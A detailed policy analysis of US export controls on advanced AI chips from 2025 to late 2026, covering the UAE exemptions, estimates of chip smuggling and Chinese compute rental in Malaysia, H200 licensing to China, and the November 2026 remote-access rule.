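In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licences for some buyers in the UAE. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the text of the rule, exempts these recipients:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
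- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends their approval;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The rule lets a listed company import any number of chips without a licence, though controls on forbidden users and uses still apply. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), Skadden expects "potentially significant additional exports". Unlimited imports are a larger break with the Diffusion Rule than the 2025 licences were, because the Diffusion Rule let even a Universal VEU put only 7% of its computing power in the UAE.

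To keep their approval, G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again. BIS did not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. The condition resembles the Diffusion Rule's headquarters test. BIS also promised to review licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company, favourably.

The July rule did not change Saudi Arabia's treatment, so Humain still needs licences. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE arrangement to serve as a template if Washington considers similar terms for other Gulf countries.

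### The UAE under the November 2026 rule

Law firms' summaries appear to differ on how the November 2026 rule, which formally removed the tiers, treats the UAE. Holland & Knight reports a new licence requirement for the country, with an exception for preapproved entities. WilmerHale and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) list new requirements only for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

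Legal 500 explains that the rule preserves the July arrangement for the UAE, under which most shipments need a licence, applications have a presumption of approval, and the listed entities are exempt.

The confusion probably comes from how BIS wrote the two rules. In July, it moved the UAE out of the country group that had triggered the licence requirement, but kept the requirement for the most powerful chips by continuing to enforce the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence provision there. When BIS deleted that provision in November, it needed new text to keep the UAE covered. Holland & Knight counts the new text, while the other two firms seem to count only countries whose treatment changed.

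The UAE's terms are stricter in one respect than those of the five new countries. An American company that is not on the UAE list needs a licence to receive chips in Abu Dhabi, but would not need one in São Paulo, provided its supplier reported the shipments.

### Bilateral deals or published caps

Supporters of negotiation argue that it gets commitments suited to each country. Their best example is G42's move away from Huawei, which changed what a major Gulf company bought. But G42 made that commitment in 2024, before either the Diffusion Rule or the deals that replaced it. The licence requirement and the prospect of American investment were apparently enough to secure it. Dropping the caps let American negotiators offer more, and because G42's approval expires, they can later refuse to renew it.

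The second benefit is investment. In its July 2026 rule, BIS cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States among its reasons for better treatment. It is hard to show that the chip deals caused any of it. MGX was already one of the first investors in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States, announced in January 2025, when the caps were still official policy. More recently, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Such investments may be profitable without any promise of chips. A matching duty adds something only if it requires investment that the funds would not have made anyway, and the July rule contains no such duty.

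The deals also tie the Gulf to American suppliers. Humain buys processors from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, and eight American companies can now build in the UAE without chip licences. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* says the older rules sent a "mixed signal" by treating a close security partner as a serious diversion risk. The deals may have made little difference to the choice of supplier in 2025, because Huawei had few chips to export and the Gulf states would probably have bought American ones under a cap too. They could matter more in the late 2020s, when Chinese suppliers may have more to sell and data centre owners will be replacing their first chips.

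The main objection to negotiated quantities is that outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them. The Commerce Department gave G42 and Humain the same 35,000 without publishing a calculation. A company that wants to join the UAE list must use an advisory opinion process that National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls "undefined". Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that BIS put the UAE in its most favoured country group although the country belongs to none of the four international export control regimes.

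Secrecy also invites suspicion about motives. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that MGX had used a digital currency from a company partly owned by the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment while the chip deal was under discussion. It found no evidence that one deal was offered in exchange for the other. The White House denied a connection, which would have been easier to test if the criteria for the chip deal had been published.

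The Diffusion Rule published its quantities, so a foreign buyer could plan around them without knowing how officials had chosen them. Defenders of negotiated quantities can answer that the tiers were hardly transparent either, since Poland never learned why it was in tier 2. The July rule also names the approved companies and requires a decision on new applicants within 30 days.

A second objection concerns how much computing power ends up abroad. The American companies on the UAE list do not face the location limits that BIS had set for Universal VEUs. The reply is that American companies would control most of the Abu Dhabi chips, if Reuters' account of the split is right, and that matching investment would expand capacity at home. These points address who owns the chips and how much computing power the United States has in total, but not the physical danger to chips abroad. After the Iranian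 strikes, a limit on how much computing power one company may put in one country looks useful for reasons that have little to do with diversion.

The oldest concern is that companies buying American chips could resell them or rent them to Chinese customers. G42's past work with Huawei shows that it had ties to China. BIS says it has an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to stop diversion. Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies have built compliance programmes to meet American security requirements. According to Legal 500, the November 2026 controls on renting computing power to Chinese companies also apply to the approved companies. These safeguards are more specific than a national cap, which would have limited the number of chips available for diversion without showing who used them. They depend on inspections and customer records that outsiders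 cannot see, so the public evidence does not show how well they work.

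## Malaysia: resale to China and computing power rented to Chinese companies

Washington licensed the Gulf's chips to a few named companies, but most buyers in Malaysia needed no American licence until November 2026, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. Malaysia's data-centre industry grew quickly in those years. American officials suspect that some of the chips delivered to Southeast Asia went on to China. Others stayed in Malaysia, where Chinese companies rented them. A forecaster who counted deliveries to Malaysia would attribute both groups of chips to Malaysia.

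### The growth of Malaysian data centres

In 2021, Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion (about $300 million) of data-centre investment, 0.4% of all the investment it approved that year. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion), 43.9% of the total, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Roughly 60% of the country's data centres are in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

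Capacity figures for Malaysia's data centres from November 2026 vary by a factor of 17, mostly because they cover different stages of construction. The Straits Times puts existing capacity at 1.4 GW. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* cites a 12.3 GW pipeline for which developers have secured electricity. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, gave a maximum demand of about 23.5 GW for the country's 117 data centres, only 55 of which were operating.

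To convert these figures to chips, the table uses two assumptions. The first is that a quarter of the power goes to AI chips and their cooling, and the rest to ordinary computing such as storage and online shopping. The second is that each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts and each B300 about 2.3, as in the Indian and Gulf examples.

| Stage | Power | H100-equivalents if H100s | H100-equivalents if B300s | Multiple of the country allocation |
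|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing capacity | 1.4 GW | 250,000 | 540,000 | 5 to 11 |
| Pipeline with electricity secured | 12.3 GW | 2.2 million | 4.7 million | 44 to 95 |
| Maximum demand of all 117 | 23.5 GW | 4.2 million | 9.0 million | 84 to 181 |

The quarter is a guess, but the comparison with the cap does not depend much on it, because Malaysia's whole allocation for 2025 to 2027, bought as H100s, would have needed 70 MW, or 5% of existing capacity.

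The larger figures are poor forecasts. Manufacturers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2022 to 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), so the last row would put almost half that number in Malaysia. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price before they had customers. He thought up to half the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never appear. In October 2026, the government responded to such contracts by announcing that data centres would have to pay for contracted electricity even if they did not use it. Bankers told the newspaper in November that lenders had halted about half of their financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects while waiting for clarity from Washington.

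### Imports and local use

Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs between January and April 2025, 32% more than in all of 2024, according to Notebookcheck. That would buy 258,000 H100s at an assumed $25,000 each, about five times the rule's allocation for one country.

Companies did not have to comply with the Diffusion Rule until 15 May. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that purchases were accelerating before the rule took effect. It found a similar jump in Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia, from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. These early shipments needed no licence, so they presumably would not have counted towards Malaysia's allocation even if BIS had enforced the cap.

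Some of the imported chips were not meant for Malaysian data centres. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and the American company Super Micro opened a plant there in late 2024 that can produce 5,000 racks a month, as TrendForce (2025) reports. A GPU can arrive in Johor as a component and leave lawfully in a finished server for a customer elsewhere. Import figures alone therefore don't show how many chips were used in Malaysia, assembled into servers for export, or smuggled.

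### Estimates of chips smuggled into China

In a 2025 working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers mentioned their stock, the figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist called this data patchy and probably unreliable, but combined it with press reports about dealers to estimate that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

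Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the largest published estimate, a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median equals 13 country allocations and would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI reached it by averaging two calculations.

One estimate, by Epoch AI, starts from 12 alleged cases of diversion in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment affects the result most. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators and journalists detect 80% of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000, but if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's central assumption was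 a 25% detection rate, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. It gives a median of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the case-based method. Both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap, so their agreement is only weak support for either estimate.

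Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. One concerns Super Micro's servers, and prosecutors have charged people in it. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company that denies wrongdoing. If both sets of allegations turned out to be badly exaggerated, Epoch AI would have to rely much more on the dealer figures, which it took largely from CNAS. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, has a median of 452,000 but also builds on the CNAS work, so the three estimates are not independent.

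Nor do they reveal how many chips passed through Malaysia, since Epoch AI did not divide its total by route.

### Trade records and court cases

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $25,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion gap would represent 128,000 chips. Epoch AI calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, but the data don't prove it. Customs agencies usually record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination, so a server made in Johor and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's exports to China. The servers may also include models that need no licence.

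Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the server data. C4ADS considers its total almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records.

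The enforcement cases vary just as much in size:

| Case | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud charges, 2025 | About $390 million of transactions | Three men charged |
| Super Micro employees, United States, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers | Co-founder and two colleagues arrested |
| Kuala Lumpur airport, June 2026 | 72 servers worth $13 million | Servers seized |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |

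Fortune (2025) reported the Singapore charges alongside a request from Washington that Malaysia monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. American prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case diverted the servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* lists Malaysia among the intermediate countries. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers to China, although prosecutors appear to believe that most of them went there.

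The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that customs officers found the 72 servers in the airport's free trade zone. Their early inquiries indicated that the servers were bound for another Asian country. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the officers seized 576 chips, about 1% of one country's allocation. The plea deal is the strongest evidence that chips reached China, but it covers a tiny part of the estimated total and does not concern Malaysia.

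### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, was once part of a Chinese gaming business. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000, which it converts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, as possible diversion, but its model includes the possibility that none of them went to China. Chips in storage or in transit might explain part of the difference.

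The US inquiry began in 2024. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive American goods. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the official reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. This is a lower standard than finding that they had diverted chips. Megaspeed has said it complies with American and local law. The list also included a Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips.

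The listing's effect is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that it would have almost no effect because BIS left out a designation that extends such listings to chips made abroad. The Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers foreign-made AI chips, so Megaspeed will still need licences, which BIS will presumably refuse.

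Malaysia's position changed within the month. Johari said on 10 November that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, his ministry denied having cleared the company. After the listing, the ministry had data-centre operators told not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

### Chinese customers of Malaysian data centres

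A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without buying them or moving them to China. According to Fortune (2025), the Malaysian government was checking a Wall Street Journal report in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and planned to take the models home.

Renting computing power to Chinese companies is an established business in Southeast Asia. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in the region, and Chinese customers have reserved much of its planned capacity for five to seven years. In May 2026, Carnegie described such rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit under American law.

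BIS had long treated rented computing as outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over these services, apparently because officials thought they needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

The legal position was less clear for a data centre with one dominant Chinese customer. In November 2026, BIS said its existing rules already required a licence for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including a company that would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times. A partner that respected this limit could still have served several large Chinese customers without any of them exceeding BIS's threshold.

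Nobody has a good figure for the total. King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The upper figure is what remains of the 20 million sold after subtracting chips that went to China or to companies without a cloud business, chips that American AI laboratories use, and some others that are not for rent. It is a ceiling on what Chinese customers could rent, and King considers it far above anything reported. The lower figure is the sum of known deals, and she thinks the actual number is probably close to it if the reports of those deals are accurate. ChinaTalk's analysts estimate about 1 million.

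King's lower figure happens to be almost the same as Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips, but the two do not overlap because Epoch AI counted only chips that physically entered China. An estimate of the computing power available to Chinese companies would need to include both figures, while a count of chips located in China would leave out the rented ones.

Cloud providers do not publish their customers' nationalities. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how much American computing power Chinese companies use unless it makes providers identify their customers.

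The evidence for Malaysia is mainly remarks from people in the industry, who told The Straits Times that about half of the country's 1.4 GW of data centre capacity served the Chinese market, and that ByteDance leased about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. These claims are consistent. Johor has 60% of the country's data centres, so if they are of average size, 90% of the state's capacity would be 54% of the national total.

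Other accounts suggest that Chinese demand is smaller. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that the largest cloud companies there were mostly Western and used their capacity mainly for themselves. A source familiar with DayOne, a large operator, said TikTok accounted for less than 40% of its 2.3 GW of bookings and that four of its five biggest customers were not Asian. Amir had a reason to play down Chinese demand while his government was talking to Washington. A list of direct customers also doesn't show who uses the chips, because an American cloud company that leases a building can rent the chips in it to someone else.

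Chinese companies can also use leased capacity for computing other than AI. The DayOne source said that TikTok used general-purpose processors there, which the chip controls do not cover. If half of the 1.4 GW serves Chinese customers and a quarter of that capacity powers H100s, those customers are using 125,000 H100s, two and a half times Malaysia's allocation. With B300s, the figure would be about 270,000 H100-equivalents. Both numbers would be lower if the Chinese customers mostly run services like TikTok.

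The practice extends to tier 1 countries such as Japan. Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent, another Chinese company, agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. That is about 34,000 H100-equivalents. The Diffusion Rule would not have capped a Japanese provider's purchases of chips for use in Japan.

### What the 2025 rule would have caught

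The cap would have slowed both smuggling and rental by reducing the number of chips that arrived. Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs would have been almost three times Malaysia's allocation if each was at least as powerful as an H100, although some came before 2025 and would not have counted. The licence requirement behind the cap might have mattered more. A Singaporean company buying chips for Malaysia would have had to apply to BIS for a licence, and officials already investigating that company could have refused it.

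However, a count of licences would not have exposed resale to China or rental to Chinese companies. If a buyer had secretly sent 10,000 licensed chips to China, BIS would have kept counting them as Malaysian until it found out. BIS would also have recorded the same total whether a Chinese company or Malaysian hospitals were using all 50,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia's allocation.

VEU reporting was better suited to finding missing chips. Companies had to report their inventories twice a year, so a shortfall like the one alleged at Megaspeed should have come to light within months. But only companies that sought VEU status and passed BIS's review had to report, and those would have been the companies that worried officials least. A company planning to resell chips had good reason not to apply, and BIS would probably not have approved one already under investigation.

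The reports would also have revealed some rentals. National VEUs had to list their customers, so BIS would have known if a Malaysian operator with that status was renting to ByteDance. But BIS might not have learned about a Chinese company that rented through an intermediary. Universal VEUs did not have the same duty to list customers. The rule restricted VEUs' training of the most advanced models for outsiders, but training a model like DeepSeek's V3 took far too little computation for the restriction to apply.

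The headquarters test worked best against openly Chinese buyers. Alibaba's cloud business opened its third Malaysian data centre in July 2025, but sales of H100s to Alibaba there had faced a presumption of denial since 2023. If Alibaba had rented the same chips from a Malaysian company, the test would have treated them as belonging to a Malaysian buyer.

Officials also have to know who ultimately owns a company. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China but could not confirm it, and the US government has spent more than a year investigating this. Under the Diffusion Rule, Megaspeed would have been a tier 2 buyer if its ultimate parent was based in Singapore, but would have faced a presumption of denial if the parent was Chinese.

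### Malaysia's own rules

Malaysia introduced its first controls specific to AI chips under American pressure. In March 2025, the trade and digital ministers formed a task force to tighten oversight, and in July the trade ministry began requiring permits for high-performance chips of American origin. Wong writes in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that the permits cover chips "entering or leaving" the country, but later accounts mention only chips that leave or pass through. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that Malaysia required no licence to import them.

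Under that design, customs officers had grounds to stop shipments like the 72 servers at the airport, but the government had no record of what had come in. On 1 December 2026, Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Without a list of imports, Malaysian officials could not check whether a company still had its chips.

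The government now plans to collect this information itself. Companies that want to build data centres would have to disclose the data centres' operators and locations and how many GPUs they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Johari later said the requirement would cover only GPUs under American export controls. The digital ministry expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

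Counting chips is likely to be easier than identifying users. Malaysia had never required operators to reveal their customers, and most operators have confidentiality agreements with them. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that in November 2026 the trade ministry still had no details from operators about customers based in China. The ministry plans to collect these details under the new disclosure rules. But Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, warned that many operators rent out only space, power and cooling, and may not know who is using the machines.

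## The rescission and the rules that followed, May 2025 to November 2026

BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without a replacement ready. The Trump administration then tried several controls on AI chips that did not use country tiers. It licensed sales to China by chip model, drafted a worldwide scheme based on the size of each installation, and in November 2026 adopted controls that depend largely on who rents a data centre's computing power.

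### The announcement of May 2025

BIS said it rescinded the rule mainly because the new requirements on companies would have held back American innovation and because ranking dozens of countries as second-tier would have harmed relations with them. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, had pressed the first point a month earlier in an 11-page submission explaining why it found individual provisions complex and impractical.

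BIS did not dispute the aim of keeping advanced chips from China. It issued three guidance documents on the same day, which Mondaq summarises:

- Anyone using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked violating American export law and should first check with the supplier that the chips had the necessary authorisations.
- Suppliers should treat it as a red flag if a cloud company would use their chips to train AI models for companies based in China or another embargoed country.
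- Companies should follow a set of recommended checks to prevent diversion.

The first document is based on a rule against handling goods made or exported in violation of American controls. BIS suspected that Chinese chip designers had used American technology without the required licences. If so, a buyer in Brazil, for example, could break the law by using their chips.

The second document covered rented computing but did not ban it. BIS tied the red flag to weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and warned that a foreign company training a model that could support such uses might be added to the Entity List. The operator of a data centre in Johor could therefore conclude that it was allowed to rent chips to an ordinary Chinese internet company. BIS later took a different view of some of these rentals.

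### Eighteen months of unenforced text

BIS said it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained in place. Until November 2026, a company that shipped 5,000 H100s to a Malaysian cloud provider without a licence or VEU approval was still breaking it, and was relying on officials not to reverse the decision not to enforce it.

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS had rewritten the existing licence requirement for about 40 countries as a worldwide one. The regulations no longer contained the older version separately, so exporters had to work out which parts of the new text repeated the old law. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the status of some of these provisions stayed unclear until the formal rescission.

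In most cases it was clear whether a sale needed a licence. Sales to China and most of the Middle East still did. The requirement was less clear for sales to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS had required a licence for these since 2023, but it had merged that requirement into the worldwide provision it was now declining to enforce.

On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that BIS was only clarifying requirements "in place since 2023". NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead describes an opening that the Commerce Department had created and left open for a year, and reports that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it. Both accounts can be right, since exporters can reasonably doubt that a requirement still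 applies even when it does. BIS did not tell data centres to stop using chips they had already received, or suppliers to stop servicing them.

The UAE's new arrangement of July 2026 relied on the worldwide provision, which was not then in use in Malaysia.

### Chip sales to China

For China itself, the administration sorted chips by model. Nvidia sold the H20, its less powerful export chip, there without a licence until April 2025, when BIS told the company by letter that it needed one. The new requirement depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips, which TPP does not measure.

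Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. At an assumed $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips, or 57,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a tier 2 country's three-year allocation.

The administration reversed itself in July and agreed to license the H20. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, brought in about $390 million from China in the last quarter of 2025.

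On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip with more than six times the TPP of the H20, and that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy* (2026). BIS carried this out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits, but Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of about 56,000, is not.

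The rule's text in the Federal Register attaches several conditions:

- The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply and that the order will not take manufacturing capacity away from chips meant for them.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely.
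- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

The 50% limit can allow large exports. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could have applied to send 200,000 to China, equal to four country allocations under the Diffusion Rule. However, the allowance depends on American demand for the same chip, which is likely to shrink as buyers move to newer ones.

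The testing condition also helped the government collect its 25%. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they had to enter the United States to reach the laboratory, and a new 25% tariff applied when they did. A direct charge on exports would have been easier to challenge, because the US Constitution forbids export taxes. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* notes that a licence application to send the same H200 to China from a third country still faced a presumption of denial.

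The easier policy did not produce sales at first. In January 2026, Reuters reported that the Chinese authorities had told customs agents not to let H200s in. Nvidia told investors in late February that American officials had approved small quantities for Chinese customers, but that it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports. For those months at least, a change in American licensing is weak evidence of how many chips arrived, because the Chinese government had its own reasons to refuse them.

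### The draft withdrawn in March 2026

The Commerce Department's first attempt at a worldwide replacement got as far as a draft. Bloomberg reported in early March 2026 that officials were considering a licence requirement for nearly all exports of advanced AI chips, with a review that became more demanding as the installation grew. The unit was Nvidia's GB300:

| Size of installation | Treatment in the draft, as reported |
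|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Simple review, with some exemptions |
| More than 1,000, below 200,000 | Clearance before applying for a licence, with possible conditions such as site visits or disclosure of the buyer's business |
| 200,000 or more, owned by one company in one country | Agreement with the host government, including security commitments and investment in American AI |

Reuters, which had seen a document describing the plan, also reported that officials might require foreign investment in American data centres or security guarantees for exports of 200,000 chips or more. The conditions for these largest exports resemble the deal Washington struck with the UAE in 2025. The Commerce Department acknowledged that officials were discussing how to formalise its approach in the Middle East.

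If a GB300 means one AI processor, 1,000 of them equal about 3,500 H100s and 200,000 equal about 710,000. If it means the whole two-processor unit, both figures double. Even by the lower count, the top step began at more than twice the 320,000 H100-equivalents that a National VEU could have had in 2027.

Compared with the Diffusion Rule, the draft would have helped a Brazilian company and hurt a French one. The Brazilian company could have planned for 100,000 chips without being limited by a country allocation. The French company would have needed clearance and a licence for the same number, which it could have bought on a signed certificate under the Diffusion Rule. Sorting by size makes some sense because a very large cluster is a concern in any country. However, a smuggler could have diverted chips through twenty small buyers, keeping each purchase in the simple category unless the review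 linked them.

The department withdrew the draft from review by other agencies later in March, and it never took legal effect. The public knows the draft only through press accounts, so its details are less certain than those of the other two schemes.

### The data-centre test of November 2026

BIS released the Diffusion Rule's replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because a presidential order had changed the government's term. It is an interim final rule, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

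Its main control requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know that it gives, or will give, companies headquartered in tier 3 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS uses the same headquarters test as before. China is the main target, but the test also covers companies from the other embargoed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Cambodia, Iraq and Haiti among them.

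Twelve million TPP is a small amount, equal to about 760 H100s or 210 B300s. Three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks hold roughly that many B300s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent with the B200. Tencent's reported deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan would be about 45 times the threshold.

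WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, which allowed more than twice as much. The comparison is a little misleading because the exception limited what a buyer from outside tier 3 could own, and Chinese companies could not use it. The November threshold limits what Chinese companies can rent, which the Diffusion Rule had mostly left alone. A Chinese company can now rent 700 H100s without a licence, though it still needs one to buy any abroad.

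DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. With 760 chips of the same rated power, the run would have taken between five and six months. The threshold therefore makes training a model of that kind in one place slow but possible, and puts much larger runs out of reach.

BIS anticipated that companies would split their capacity among several buildings, so it counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and workloads as one system, even when the link is only digital. Unlinked sites each get their own 12 million. This way of counting suits training, where chips have to exchange data constantly, but it is less suited to running finished models, which a company can do from ten unconnected sites almost as easily as from one.

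It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each company separately or to all restricted companies at a site combined. BIS writes of computing power provided to "an entity", and National Law Review (2026) also describes the test in terms of one company. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which could mean adding them up. A data centre with ten Chinese customers using 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if their use were combined. It is also unclear how the length of a rental affects the count. TPP is a rate of computing, so on a literal reading a company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, and one that rents 750 for three years does not.

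### What suppliers and data centres have to find out

The control depends on what the supplier knows, so BIS requires the supplier to obtain information before shipping about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether companies or people in tier 3 countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

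The checks extend beyond direct customers. Holland & Knight explains that BIS also counts computing power rented by, for example, a Singaporean company that uses it to train or provide models for a Chinese company. An honest operator that leases out only space and electricity could find it hard to establish whether this is happening.

BIS's licence requirement also applies to changes after delivery. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer a year after its chips arrive, the owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers must warn recipients of this requirement, and data centres owned by American companies are not exempt.

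BIS gave operators that already had Chinese customers above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they would have trouble getting more chips, since BIS did not order them to switch anything off. According to Legal 500, it is unclear what will happen to applicants still without a licence at the deadline, or which factors BIS will weigh in its case-by-case reviews.

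The one exception is that no licence is necessary if the data centre provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products and content, and the supplier reports this to BIS. ByteDance could use the exception for the chips that choose TikTok videos, but would lose it if those chips also generated text or video. American officials would have trouble detecting the additional use from a customer list, because the same customer can do both on the same hardware.

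### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS said these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. All five had been in tier 2. Adding them raised the number of countries covered by the licence requirement from about 40 to about 45.

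BIS set no quota for any of the five. When it reviews an application, it considers the effect on national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The last two factors resemble BIS's first criterion for tier 1, but here they affect individual licences, so a government that improves its controls could benefit without waiting for a new country list.

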